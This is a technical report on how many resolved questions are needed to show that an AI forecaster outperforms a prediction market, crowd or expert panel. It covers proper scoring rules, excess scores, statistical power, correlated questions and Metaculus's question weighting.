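# How Many Resolved Questions It Takes to Show That an AI Forecaster Beats a Crowd or a Market

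## Forecast scores, baselines and the excess score

An AI forecaster is a computer system, usually a large language model with access to recent news, that gives probabilities for events whose outcome is not yet known. In early 2026, for example, the online forecasting platform Metaculus asked competing bots for the probability that OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. A question resolves when someone checks the criteria fixed in advance and records what happened. The organisers then score each probability against the outcome. They usually compare the AI with a strong human reference, which may be the price on a prediction market, the combined forecast of a crowd or the median forecast of a panel of experts. The AI's excess score is its score minus the reference's score on the same question. An AI beats the market or the crowd if its excess score would average above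 zero over a very long run of questions.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts from language models and human experts on the same 200 questions. The experts beat the best model by a margin that luck alone would produce less than once in a thousand tries. By 2026, the gap had narrowed enough for the Forecasting Research Institute to publish *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (superforecasters are people selected for top past accuracy). When models and people are that close, chance in how events turn out can easily hide any remaining difference.

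### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the score defined here. Some studies still use the doubled scale, so a reader has to halve their figures before comparing them with those from other studies.

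Brier worried that forecasters would study the scoring system more closely than the weather and shade their forecasts to suit it. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a natural-looking rule that is not proper, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

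The Brier score does not, and the algebra is short. Write p for the true chance of the event, meaning the probability that a perfect forecaster with the available information would give. Nobody ever observes it. If a forecaster reports q, her average Brier score, as Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, sets it out, is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best report is p. A forecaster does not know p, but if she substitutes her own belief for it, the same algebra shows that her best report is that belief. She cannot change the term p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the event is and is the same for everyone who answers the question.

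The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and the maximum is zero, for a correct forecast of 100%. In the die example, the honest forecast of 17% now has the best average score, −0.45, compared with −0.54 for 5% and −0.50 for 30%. The log score penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not, and a forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity. Partly for this reason, Metaculus keeps yes/no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

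Lower is better for one score and higher is better for the other, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) finds both conventions in the literature. In this report, a positive excess score always means the AI was more accurate.

### The three baselines

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that might pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of $0.30 then corresponds to a probability of about 30% (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd prediction systems*). Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up.

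To make a crowd forecast, a platform asks many people for probabilities and combines them, without any trading. Metaculus's Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. An expert median is the median forecast of a few people with good records. For its bot tournaments, Metaculus pays a team of experienced forecasters, whom it calls Pros. Other studies use superforecasters. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, gave that label to the top 2% of its participants each season.

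All three are hard to beat because combining forecasts cancels errors. Suppose the true chance is 60% and two people answer 50% and 70%. Each is off by ten points, but their average is exactly right. If they answer 70% and 80%, both are too high, and their average, 75%, is better than the second forecast but worse than the first. In general, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance, which measures how spread out they are. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) discusses this identity as the diversity prediction theorem. It means that the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. The review *Forecasting* (2020) adds that the average can do much better when individual forecasts fall on both sides of the truth. The identity does not guarantee that the crowd beats most of its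 members, and it applies to means, while many platforms use medians. In practice, the crowd usually does beat most of its members, as Metaculus reports for its Community Prediction.

How much error cancels when forecasts are averaged depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If ten forecasters each had a typical error of 15 percentage points and their errors were independent, their average forecast would have a typical error of about 4.7 points. If any two of them had errors correlated at 0.5, because they read the same news, the average's typical error would be about 11 points, and no number of extra forecasters could bring it below 10.6. An AI can therefore beat a crowd by avoiding an error that the crowd shares.

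The baselines also differ in strength. *Crowd prediction systems* covers 136 questions from the last season of the Good Judgment Project, scored on Brier's doubled scale. Small elite crowds of 122 and 139 people beat ordinary crowds three times their size by 0.045, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.025 to 0.065. Polls beat markets by only 0.015, with an interval of about −0.005 to 0.035, so the data do not show that either is more accurate. A crowd's accuracy also depends on how the platform combines its forecasts. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, an earlier experiment with 261 events and more than 2,400 participants, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of polled forecasts. An AI could therefore beat the simple mean of an open crowd's forecasts and still be less accurate than a panel of superforecasters.

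### Subtracting the baseline's score

A raw score alone is almost no evidence of skill, because easy questions give even poor forecasters good scores. If every question in a set has a true chance of 5%, an AI that always answers 15% overstates the chance by a factor of three but still averages a Brier score of 0.0575. A perfect forecaster averages 0.25, a worse score, on events with a true chance of 50%. Gneiting and Raftery note that weather is more predictable in some places and seasons than in others, and they treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

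Subtraction deals with this. If the baseline forecast is m, the AI's forecast is a and the outcome is o, the excess Brier score is (m − o)² − (a − o)². Its average, by the formula above, is

(m − p)² − (a − p)².

The term p(1 − p), which made some questions harder than others, cancels, leaving the baseline's squared distance from the true chance minus the AI's. An AI that copies the market price gets an excess score of exactly zero, however good its raw score is.

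Subtracting the baseline's score also keeps the rule proper. The AI cannot change that score, so the same forecast optimises both the raw score and the excess score. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which divides the improvement over a reference by the greatest possible improvement, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. If the AI and the reference answered different questions, plain subtraction is not available, and the comparison needs a difficulty adjustment, a statistical correction for how hard each side's questions were.

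Both forecasts must date from the same moment, because a later one would benefit from extra news. If the aim is to test the AI's own judgement, it should not see the baseline. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots and relied mainly on spot scores, which count only the forecast standing at one specified time.

Metaculus multiplies log scores by 100, so its head-to-head score for two forecasters on a yes/no question is 100 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. Liptay (2024), in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, illustrates the scale with questions that have a true chance of 50%. A forecaster who answers either 28% or 72% at random loses an average of about 11 points per question to one who answers 50%.

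The platform's leaderboards use the peer score, which is a forecaster's average head-to-head score against every other participant on the question. The peer scores on a question always sum to zero. A positive one is easy to over-read, because it measures the forecaster against individuals and not against their combined forecast. Suppose two people answer 40% and 80%, and an AI answers 60%, which is simply their median. The AI's peer score is +5.9 if the event happens and +14.4 if it does not. Its head-to-head score against the median is zero in both cases. (Metaculus also publishes something called a Baseline score. That one compares a forecast with a flat guess, 50% on a yes/no question, and has nothing to do with markets or crowds.)

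### A market at 60% and an AI at 70%

Suppose the market price is 60%, the AI's forecast is 70%, and the true chance is also 70%.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average at a true chance of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market's Brier score | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| AI's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| AI's excess Brier score | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| AI's head-to-head score | +15.4 | −28.8 | +2.2 |

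The AI's whole advantage is an average gain of 0.01 per question, which is the square of the ten-point error in the market price. Ten points is a large disagreement with a liquid market, and here the AI is entirely right. Yet on any single question it either gains seven times that average or loses thirteen times as much. The head-to-head score follows the same pattern, averaging 2.2 per question when each result is either 15.4 or −28.8. On both scores, one outcome moves the result by about ten times the AI's average advantage.

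Subtracting the baseline's score removes the question's difficulty from the average, but not the luck. When the two forecasts differ, the outcome determines which one scores better, and this part of the score is outcome noise.

On ten independent questions of this kind, the AI finishes 0.10 ahead in total if seven of the events happen and 0.10 behind if six happen. If the true chance of each event is 70%, six or fewer happen about 35% of the time, so the AI would lose that often to a market that is ten points off, even though its own forecasts are exactly right. Counting wins does not help either. If the market were right and the true chance were 60%, the AI would on average lose 0.01 per question but still beat the market on six questions in ten.

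The choice of score also affects which disagreements matter most. Suppose the market gives an event a 2% chance and the AI gives it 1%. If the event does not happen, the AI gains 0.0003 on the Brier score or 1.0 head-to-head point. If it does, the AI loses 0.02 or 69 points. The Brier loss is much smaller than the 0.13 in the first example, but the head-to-head loss is more than twice the 28.8 there. A log-based average over a hundred questions can therefore depend on one or two surprises, while a Brier average is barely affected by whether the AI can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

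Margins in tournaments are now about as small as the one in the example. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the team of top bots finished 1.25 head-to-head points per question behind the Pros on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. To show that an AI beats its baseline, an evaluator has to establish that an average of a point or two is above zero when single outcomes move the score by fifteen or thirty points. The number of questions needed grows with the square of the ratio of these swings to the average.

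## Why the margin is small and how many questions reveal it

The AI's average advantage on a question and the size of the swings around it both depend on the true chance p, the baseline forecast m and the AI's forecast a. The advantage depends on squared errors, while the swings depend on the gap between the two forecasts. An error of five points is 0.05, but its square is only 0.0025, so when the forecasts are close, the swings are far larger than the advantage. The formulas below hold for yes/no questions with independent outcomes. Correlated questions provide less evidence, so real evaluations need more questions.

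### The baseline's own error limits the margin

The previous section gave the AI's expected excess Brier score as

(m − p)² − (a − p)².

The second square cannot be negative, so the margin is at most (m − p)², the baseline's squared error. An AI that always reports the true chance reaches this limit. If the market price is off by ten percentage points, the margin is at most 0.01 per question. The limit falls to 0.0025 if the price is off by five points and 0.0009 if it is off by three. For events with a true chance of 50%, these limits are about 2.0, 0.5 and 0.18 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale.

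If the market price equals the true chance, the first square is zero and the AI's expected excess score cannot be positive. The score is zero if the AI's forecast matches the price, and any gap between them lowers it by the square of that gap. Even a perfect forecaster would have a tiny margin over a strong baseline, so a tiny margin doesn't show that the AI is weak.

The same expression can be rearranged as

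2(a − m)(p − (a + m)/2).

The AI scores better on average if the true chance is on its side of the midpoint between the two forecasts. Henzi and Ziegel (2021) derive this as part of a more general result in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*. If the market is at 60% and the AI at 70%, the midpoint is 65%, so over many such questions the AI scores better if more than 65% of the events happen. It can do so even when its forecasts are inaccurate. If the true chance is 90%, the AI's forecast is 20 points too low, but its expected margin is 0.05, five times what it would be if the true chance were 70%.

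### Disagreement creates the noise

On any one question the excess Brier score can take only two values. It is (a − m)(2 − a − m) if the event happens and −(a − m)(a + m) if it does not. The distance between them is twice the disagreement. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average, is that distance multiplied by √(p(1 − p)):

2|a − m|√(p(1 − p)).

In the earlier example, where the market is at 60% and the AI correctly forecasts 70%, the two possible score differences are 0.20 apart. Multiplying that gap by √(0.7 × 0.3), which is 0.458, gives a standard deviation of 0.092, about nine times the average difference of 0.01. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives this calculation in a form that works for any score.

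An evaluator never knows p, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed one quarter, so the standard deviation on a question cannot exceed the disagreement. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) uses this to show that the noise in an average over N questions is at most δ/√N, where δ is the root-mean-square disagreement between the two sets of forecasts. An evaluator can calculate this limit from the forecasts alone, before any question resolves. With 100 questions and a δ of 0.10, or ten percentage points, the limit is 0.01. MacKay concludes that the two average scores would have to differ by more than 0.02 before luck became an implausible explanation.

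If the AI's probabilities are exactly right and the market's are typically off by ten percentage points, the expected difference between their scores is only 0.01, half of the 0.02 the test requires.

### From the noise to a number of questions

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), of the AI company Anthropic, gives the standard sample-size formula for comparing two language models. The formula is for tests in general and applies directly to excess scores. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none. The observed average must then be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the standard deviation per question divided by √n.

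If the AI's true margin sat exactly at that threshold, the test would detect it only half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, which is the usual target for statistical power, the true margin has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. The total is 2.80 standard errors, and 2.80 squared is about 7.85, so

n = 7.85 × (variance per question) / (expected margin)².

With the market at 60% and the AI at 70%, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 0.0084, so the number of questions needed is 7.85 × 0.0084 / 0.0001, or about 660. This assumes that the AI's probability is exactly right on every question and the market's is always ten percentage points off.

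More generally, if the AI is exactly right and the baseline is off by d, the expected margin is d² and the variance is 4p(1 − p)d². One factor of d² cancels:

n = 7.85 × 4p(1 − p) / d².

| Baseline's error (AI exactly right) | Expected margin | Questions at a true chance of 50% | At 20% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.01 | 785 | 500 | 285 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 3,140 | 2,010 | 1,130 |
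| 3 points | 0.0009 | 8,700 | 5,600 | 3,100 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 19,600 | 12,600 | 7,100 |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | 78,500 | 50,200 | 28,300 |

Halving the baseline's error quadruples the number of questions needed. The margin shrinks to a quarter of its size while the noise only halves, so the ratio of noise to margin doubles, and the number of questions grows with the square of that ratio.

For the same gap between two forecasts, it takes fewer questions to show which is better when the events are rarer, because their outcomes are more predictable. In practice this helps less than it appears to in the table, because forecasters have less room to disagree about rare events. A market that gives a 12% chance to events with a true chance of 10% overstates the risk by a fifth, but it would still take about 7,100 questions to show that an AI forecasting 10% was better.

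Most evaluators have a fixed number of questions and want to know what difference they could detect. With 100 questions on events near 50%, a test would have 80% power to show that a perfect AI beats the baseline only if the baseline were typically off by 28 points. With 1,000 questions, the baseline would have to be off by about nine points. In an example with ordinary test questions, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 0.03 in average score takes 969 questions. He suggests that new tests of language models should have at least 1,000. A forecasting benchmark of that size would still be too small to detect most of the errors one might expect in a good market.

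Miller also recommends running a model several times on each question and averaging its scores. In one of his examples with 198 questions, going from one run to ten cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. Averaging reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers but not the noise from outcomes, because each event resolves only once.

Significant results from small tests also exaggerate the margin. With 100 questions in the 60%-against-70% example, the standard error is 0.0092, so an observed margin must reach 0.018 to be significant. The AI would reach that about 19% of the time. Since its true margin is 0.01, every significant result in its favour would overstate its advantage by at least 80%.

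The 5% error rate also assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of questions in advance. Henzi and Ziegel simulated two equally good forecasters over 600 questions and let the evaluator stop early if the difference was significant after 150, 300 or 450. A standard one-sided test with a nominal error rate of 5% then gave a false positive 12% of the time.

### Comparing scores question by question

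All these counts depend on subtracting the two scores on each question before measuring the noise. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes an AI forecasting system, uses this method on the grounds that separate confidence intervals around each forecaster's Brier score make a small but consistent gap hard to detect. In the running example, the AI's and the market's scores rise and fall together because both get a good score if the event happens and a bad one if it does not. Treating the scores as unrelated would raise the variance from 0.0084 to 0.042 and the number of questions from 660 to about 3,300. If the questions also differed in difficulty, the separate intervals would be even wider.

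The report's own illustration, however, makes the task look easier than it is. It describes a forecaster whose probability is always 1% closer to the true outcome, and who therefore gains on every question, with hardly any noise to overcome. Real forecasters can be closer to the true chance, but they can't ensure that they are closer to the outcome every time. If an AI says 50% and is exactly right, and the market says 49%, the AI scores slightly worse than the market whenever the event fails to happen, which is half the time. Detecting that one-point advantage takes the 78,500 questions shown in the bottom row of the table.

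### The log score gives nearly the same count

Head-to-head scores are larger numbers than Brier scores, but their average and standard deviation are larger by about the same factor. In the running example, the average head-to-head score is 2.16. The two possible scores are 44.2 points apart, so the standard deviation is 44.2 × 0.458, or 20.2. With these values, Miller's formula gives about 690 questions, compared with 660 for the Brier score.

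The log and Brier scores give similar results because their ratios of noise to margin are the same when the disagreement d is small. Before Metaculus multiplies by 100, the expected log margin of an exactly right AI is about d²/(2p(1 − p)) and the standard deviation is about d/√(p(1 − p)), so the ratio is 2√(p(1 − p))/d, as it is for the Brier score. For forecasts of 60% and 70%, Henzi and Ziegel's formula puts the log score's version of the midpoint at 65.1% instead of 65%.

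Serafini and colleagues found the same agreement with much rarer events. They compared two forecasts over 10,000 map cells, one giving each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that chance. Both scores favoured the higher forecast if more than 12 cells had an earthquake and the lower one if fewer than two did. Results from two to 12 were inconclusive. If the true chance were 0.1%, the expected number of cells with an earthquake would be ten, and more than 12 would have one only about a fifth of the time. So even a threefold disagreement over 10,000 cells would usually go unresolved, because nearly all the evidence comes from the few cells with an earthquake.

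For unlikely events, the Brier score and the log score need different numbers of questions, and which needs fewer depends on whether the market's probability is too high or too low. Suppose the AI correctly says 1% and the market says 2%. The Brier score needs about 3,100 questions and the log score about 3,950. If the AI correctly says 2% and the market says 1%, the Brier score needs about 6,150 and the log score about 4,970. The log score penalizes underestimating a rare event more heavily, so it needs fewer questions to reveal that mistake.

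Some evidence suggests that the log score works better than the Brier score when questions have more than two possible answers. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, simulated matches that could end in a home win, a draw or an away win. Identifying the perfect forecasts took fewer matches with the log score than with the Brier score. This is a reason to prefer the log score for such questions, but a comparison on yes/no questions still needs about as many of them.

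Real head-to-head scores also depart from the formula's assumptions. When Metaculus analysed its first bot tournament in September 2024, before the season had ended, most scores were fairly symmetrical, but there were more extreme ones than a bell curve would produce. The bot then leading the head-to-head table had a 95% interval of −14 to 28 points per question, based on the equivalent of at most 47 independent questions. Repeatedly resampling the same scores gave an interval of −8 to 20. Metaculus concluded that such tournaments are far noisier than most people, including its own staff, would think.

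An evaluator can also estimate the standard deviation per question from a published interval. In spring 2026, the top bots trailed by 1.25 points on 99 questions, with an interval of about 3.6 points either side. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 18 points, close to the 20 in the running example. If the true gap were 1.25 points, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,650 questions, or nearly seventeen tournaments of that size.

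### When the AI makes errors too

So far we have assumed that the AI always reports the true chance, which no real forecaster does. Suppose instead that the market's typical error is five percentage points and the AI's is four, that neither is too high or too low on average, and that their errors are independent. The AI's expected margin is then 0.05² − 0.04² = 0.0025 − 0.0016 = 0.0009.

The noise depends on how far apart the two forecasts are. When errors are independent, their squares add, so the average squared disagreement is 0.0025 + 0.0016 = 0.0041, which corresponds to a typical gap of 6.4 points. For events near 50%, the count is

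n = 7.85 × 0.0041 / 0.0009² ≈ 40,000.

If the true chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would still be about 26,500.

An AI with a typical error of four points is a real improvement on a market with a typical error of five, but showing this takes about 40,000 independent questions, far more than any forecasting tournament has. The count is so high because the AI's errors reduce the margin, which is the market's squared error minus the AI's, and also add noise by pushing the two forecasts further apart. Against the same market, a perfect AI needs 3,140 questions to show its advantage. An AI with an independent error of two points needs about 5,200, one with three points about 10,400, and one with four and a half about 157,000.

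The number of questions needed depends heavily on whether the AI and the market make the same mistakes. Suppose the market's five-point error has two independent parts: a four-point error that it shares with the AI and a three-point error of its own. (The squares still add up, since 16 + 9 = 25.) The AI and the market are each exactly as accurate as before, so the expected margin is still 0.0009. But the shared error shifts both forecasts equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The typical disagreement is now only three points, and the number of questions needed falls from 40,000 to 8,700.

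Showing that an AI beats the market is far easier when the AI mostly agrees with the market and corrects one kind of mistake. An equally accurate AI that forecasts independently is harder to rank because it disagrees with the market more. It may well be more useful, though, since blending its forecasts with the market's would cancel some of the errors in both.

### What simulations show

A simulation can show how often a test picks the better forecaster, because the programmer sets the true chances. Nikos Bosse ran one for Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*. He drew 1,000 true chances at random between 0 and 100%, generated an outcome for each and compared a perfect forecaster with several noisy ones. To make the noisy forecasts, he converted each true chance to log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), added a random error and converted back. This scale rightly treats a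 move from 94.5% to 99.5% as much larger than one from 50% to 55%.

The random errors had standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. At 0.5, the forecasts were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Bosse scored every forecaster with the log score and used a paired t-test, which compares the average difference in scores with its standard error. He repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and the forecaster with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the test found a significant difference in fewer than half of the repetitions.

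The formulas above come close to these results. For the forecaster at noise level 0.5, they predict a 24% chance of beating the perfect forecaster over 50 questions, as in the simulation. They also predict that a test over 100 questions would have only a 17% chance of detecting the difference, and that 80% power would require about 800 questions. For the noisiest forecaster, whose average log score was worse by 0.08, it would require about 230 questions.

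A commenter under Bosse's post showed the same effect without a simulation. Suppose each event has a 45% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 45% while another says 55%. By the midpoint rule, the less accurate forecaster scores better if more than half of the events happen. The chance of that is 24% with 51 questions and still 8% with 201.

Aldous simulated a tournament with 100 questions whose true chances ran from 5% to 95% in steps of ten percentage points. Each forecaster's estimates were off by a fixed amount, too high or too low at random. He recorded how often the more accurate of two forecasters got the better score. The third column below gives some of these results, and the last two columns apply this section's formulas to the same mix of questions.

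| Error of the better forecaster | Error of the worse forecaster | Better forecaster wins over 100 questions | A test over 100 questions detects the difference | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 points | 73% | 9% | 2,100 |
| 0 points | 10 points | 87% | 23% | 530 |
| 5 points | 10 points | 77% | 13% | 1,170 |
| 10 points | 15 points | 78% | 13% | 1,090 |
| 10 points | 20 points | 92% | 37% | 290 |

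In these simulations, a forecaster with a typical error of ten points beats one with a typical error of fifteen nearly four times in five, but the margin is large enough to rule out luck only about one time in eight. Someone who had to pick one of the two could reasonably go with the winner, but could not claim to have shown that the winner was better. The two simulated forecasters also make independent errors. If an AI and a market shared many of their errors, it would take fewer questions to show the same difference in accuracy.

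### Whether such small differences matter

In the comments under the post, Bosse argued that a forecaster who is consistently off by ten percentage points is worse in a way that matters, and that standard tests have trouble detecting even a difference of that size. Bosse was replying to another commenter, who had asked whether anyone should care which of two forecasters is better if they are so close that 100 questions cannot separate them.

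The difference between an AI's log score and a market's can be expressed as betting profit. MacKay describes Kelly betting, in which a gambler stakes the fraction of her money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. If an AI bets this way at the market's prices, its total log score minus the market's equals the logarithm of the factor by which its money grows. An AI that correctly says 70% when the market says 60% therefore grows its money at a compound rate of about 2.2% per question. After 100 such bets in a row, ignoring fees and the effect of its bets on the price, it would typically have almost nine times its starting money. Yet a significance test on the same 100 questions would fail to detect the AI's advantage about four times in five.

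The objection is much stronger when the AI has a four-point error and the market has a five-point one. Near 50%, the AI's advantage is worth about 0.18% per question. A gambler who followed the AI's forecasts for 100 bets would typically end up about 20% richer before fees, but would have a 44% chance of losing money. For most purposes, it would not matter much which forecast someone used. It could still matter to someone making thousands of decisions, or to a researcher who wants to know whether AI forecasting has overtaken the market.

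Another commenter thought the simulated differences might be too small. Average scores among the top 20 forecasters in a recent Metaculus cup differed by about 0.05, which he compared to Bosse's highest noise level. But luck also contributes to the spread of observed scores. With Bosse's two noisiest forecasters, chance alone would typically move the average difference over 50 questions by 0.03 to 0.06. A spread of 0.05 among top forecasters could therefore arise with little or no difference in skill.

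In 2010 MacKay won his mathematics department's World Cup prediction tournament by 0.002, on a scale like the Brier score's. The runner-up had submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. MacKay estimated that a lead over 64 matches would have to exceed about 0.02 to be convincing, and concluded that he had probably been lucky. If 0.002 had been his true advantage over the bookmakers, showing it with 80% power would have taken nearly 200 World Cups. Betting on it would also have earned him nothing, because the advantage was smaller than the bookmakers' profit margin.

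## Correlated questions and tests that allow for them

In 2024 Metaculus asked a separate yes/no question for each of 15 countries about whether it would confirm infections with Clade I mpox, one of the two main types of the virus, before 1 January 2025. If the virus spread, many of the questions would resolve yes, and if it stayed contained, most would resolve no. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* uses this group to explain why 15 correlated questions can provide much less evidence of skill than 15 independent ones. If all 15 always resolved the same way, they would provide no more evidence than a single question about whether any new country would confirm a case. But some countries are more exposed than others, and it takes skill to say which, so the group provides more evidence than one question but less than 15 independent ones.

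The sample sizes in the previous section assume independent questions. For a correlated set, an evaluator needs the effective number of questions, which is the number of independent questions that would provide as much evidence as the set does.

### When score differences move together

Correlated outcomes do not always make a comparison noisier. What matters is whether the differences between the AI's scores and the baseline's are correlated. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a proposed benchmark that compares AI forecasts with market prices, rewrite the difference in a form that shows when this happens. In the notation used here, the excess Brier score on a question is

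m² − a² + 2(a − m)o.

The outcome o appears only in the last term, multiplied by the disagreement. If two events tend to happen together and the AI's forecasts are above the baseline on both, or below it on both, its gains and losses on the two questions also tend to happen together. If its forecast is above the baseline on one and below it on the other, a gain on one question tends to offset a loss on the other.

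Suppose the baseline gives each of the 15 countries a 30% chance and the AI gives each 20%. The AI gains 0.05 for every country without a confirmed case and loses 0.15 for every country with one. It finishes 0.75 ahead if the virus reaches none of the countries and 2.25 behind if the virus reaches all of them. Now suppose the AI gives eight countries 20% and the other seven 40%. It finishes 0.09 behind if the virus reaches none and 0.29 behind if the virus reaches all, so its score depends much more on which countries the virus reaches than on how many. If the virus reaches exactly the seven countries the AI put at 40%, the AI finishes 1.31 ahead.

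An AI's advantage can also come from a single insight. If the crowd has misjudged how fast mpox is spreading, it is wrong in the same direction on all 15 questions. An AI that has found one good epidemiological report will have a better expected score on all of them, but that is little evidence of how well it would forecast elections or interest rates.

### The effective number of questions

Suppose n questions fall into clusters of k, and any two score differences in the same cluster have correlation r. If each difference has variance v, the total for a cluster has variance kv from the individual questions plus k(k − 1)rv from the pairs. That is 1 + (k − 1)r times what it would be for independent questions, so the effective number is

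n / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With a correlation of 0.3, 99 questions in groups of three count as 99/1.6, or about 62, independent questions. The confidence interval is 26% wider than one calculated as if the questions were independent. The AI that correctly says 70% when the market says 60% would need about 1,060 questions instead of 660. At the same correlation, the 15 mpox questions would count as fewer than three independent questions.

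Nechepurenko and Shuvalov plan rounds of seven Polymarket questions each, chosen for heavy trading and current interest. They calculate that 50 rounds, or about 350 forecasts, would give 80% power to detect a margin of 0.02 with a one-sided test. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which they acknowledge may not hold if several markets in a round concern the same election. With a correlation of 0.1 within rounds, they would need about 560 forecasts.

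Small correlations can greatly reduce the effective sample size when they affect many pairs of questions. In the example with 99 questions, most pairs come from different clusters and are independent, so the correlation averaged over all pairs is only 0.006. That still reduces the effective sample size by 37 questions.

If one factor affects every question equally, the whole set is a single cluster and the formula becomes n/(1 + (n − 1)r). At a correlation of 0.02, 100 questions count as about 34, a thousand as about 48, and ten thousand as just under 50, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. Even a small shared effect can produce such a correlation. If the state of the world moves the chance of every event from 50% to either 57% or 43%, the outcomes have a correlation of about 0.02. So do the score differences of an AI that gives a higher probability than the baseline on every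 question. With 50 effective questions and the noise of the 60%-against-70% example, the smallest margin a test could detect with 80% power is about 0.036. The AI's margin in that example is 0.01, so no number of further questions from the same period would reliably reveal it. The evaluator would have to wait for a new period, in which the shared factor might take a different value.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. A forecaster in 2023, answering questions about US politics in 2025, might consider the presidential election a toss-up. It could still pick a winner and answer all the other questions as if that candidate had won. Half the time its forecasts would look excellent, and half the time they would fail together, so hundreds of questions would provide little more evidence of its skill than one.

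Automatically generated question sets can be large without being diverse. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues argue in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) that questions built from recurring data, such as stock prices and sports statistics, tend to be highly correlated. Partly to avoid losing statistical power, they had AI agents write 1,499 questions from news articles and company reports. A language model compared pairs of questions on the same topic and rated 70% completely different. The ratings compare the questions' content, and questions about different people or institutions can still depend on the same event. For example, the set includes 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and many of them could depend on whether a ceasefire held.

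Bosse and colleagues sort the questions into 12 topics, and the largest has 337. If score differences within a topic had a correlation of 0.02 and different topics were independent, the 1,499 questions would count as about 330 independent questions. At a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 80. Nobody has measured these correlations in this set, and they may be close to zero for a broad topic such as regulation.

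### How Metaculus weights its questions

Metaculus developed its method of weighting questions for its first bot tournament, which ran from July to October 2024. An independent question has a weight of 1, and a correlated one has less. A hundred copies of the same question would each have a weight of 1/100, so together they would count as one question.

When Metaculus repeats a question later, it gives the second version a weight of 1/2, the third 1/3 and the fourth 1/4. It does this because the versions are correlated and because forecasts on the earlier version are usually public by then, so a bot can do well on the repeat by copying them.

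Many of the tournament's questions came in logically related groups. Because the bots answered only yes/no questions, the organisers turned a numerical question such as "What will US GDP growth be?" into several, asking whether growth would exceed 2%, whether it would exceed 4% and so on. In a group of N such questions, each has a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). The last column of the table gives the correlation at which the effective number of questions from the cluster formula would equal the group's total weight.

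| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Correlation that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 |

The largest group in the tournament had six questions. Metaculus gives 64 as the example of a basketball championship with one question per team.

The organisers used their judgement to weight questions that were similar but neither repeats nor logically related, such as those on Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's approval ratings on two dates a month apart. About 40% of the questions had a weight of 1 and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so a hundred questions counted as roughly 70.

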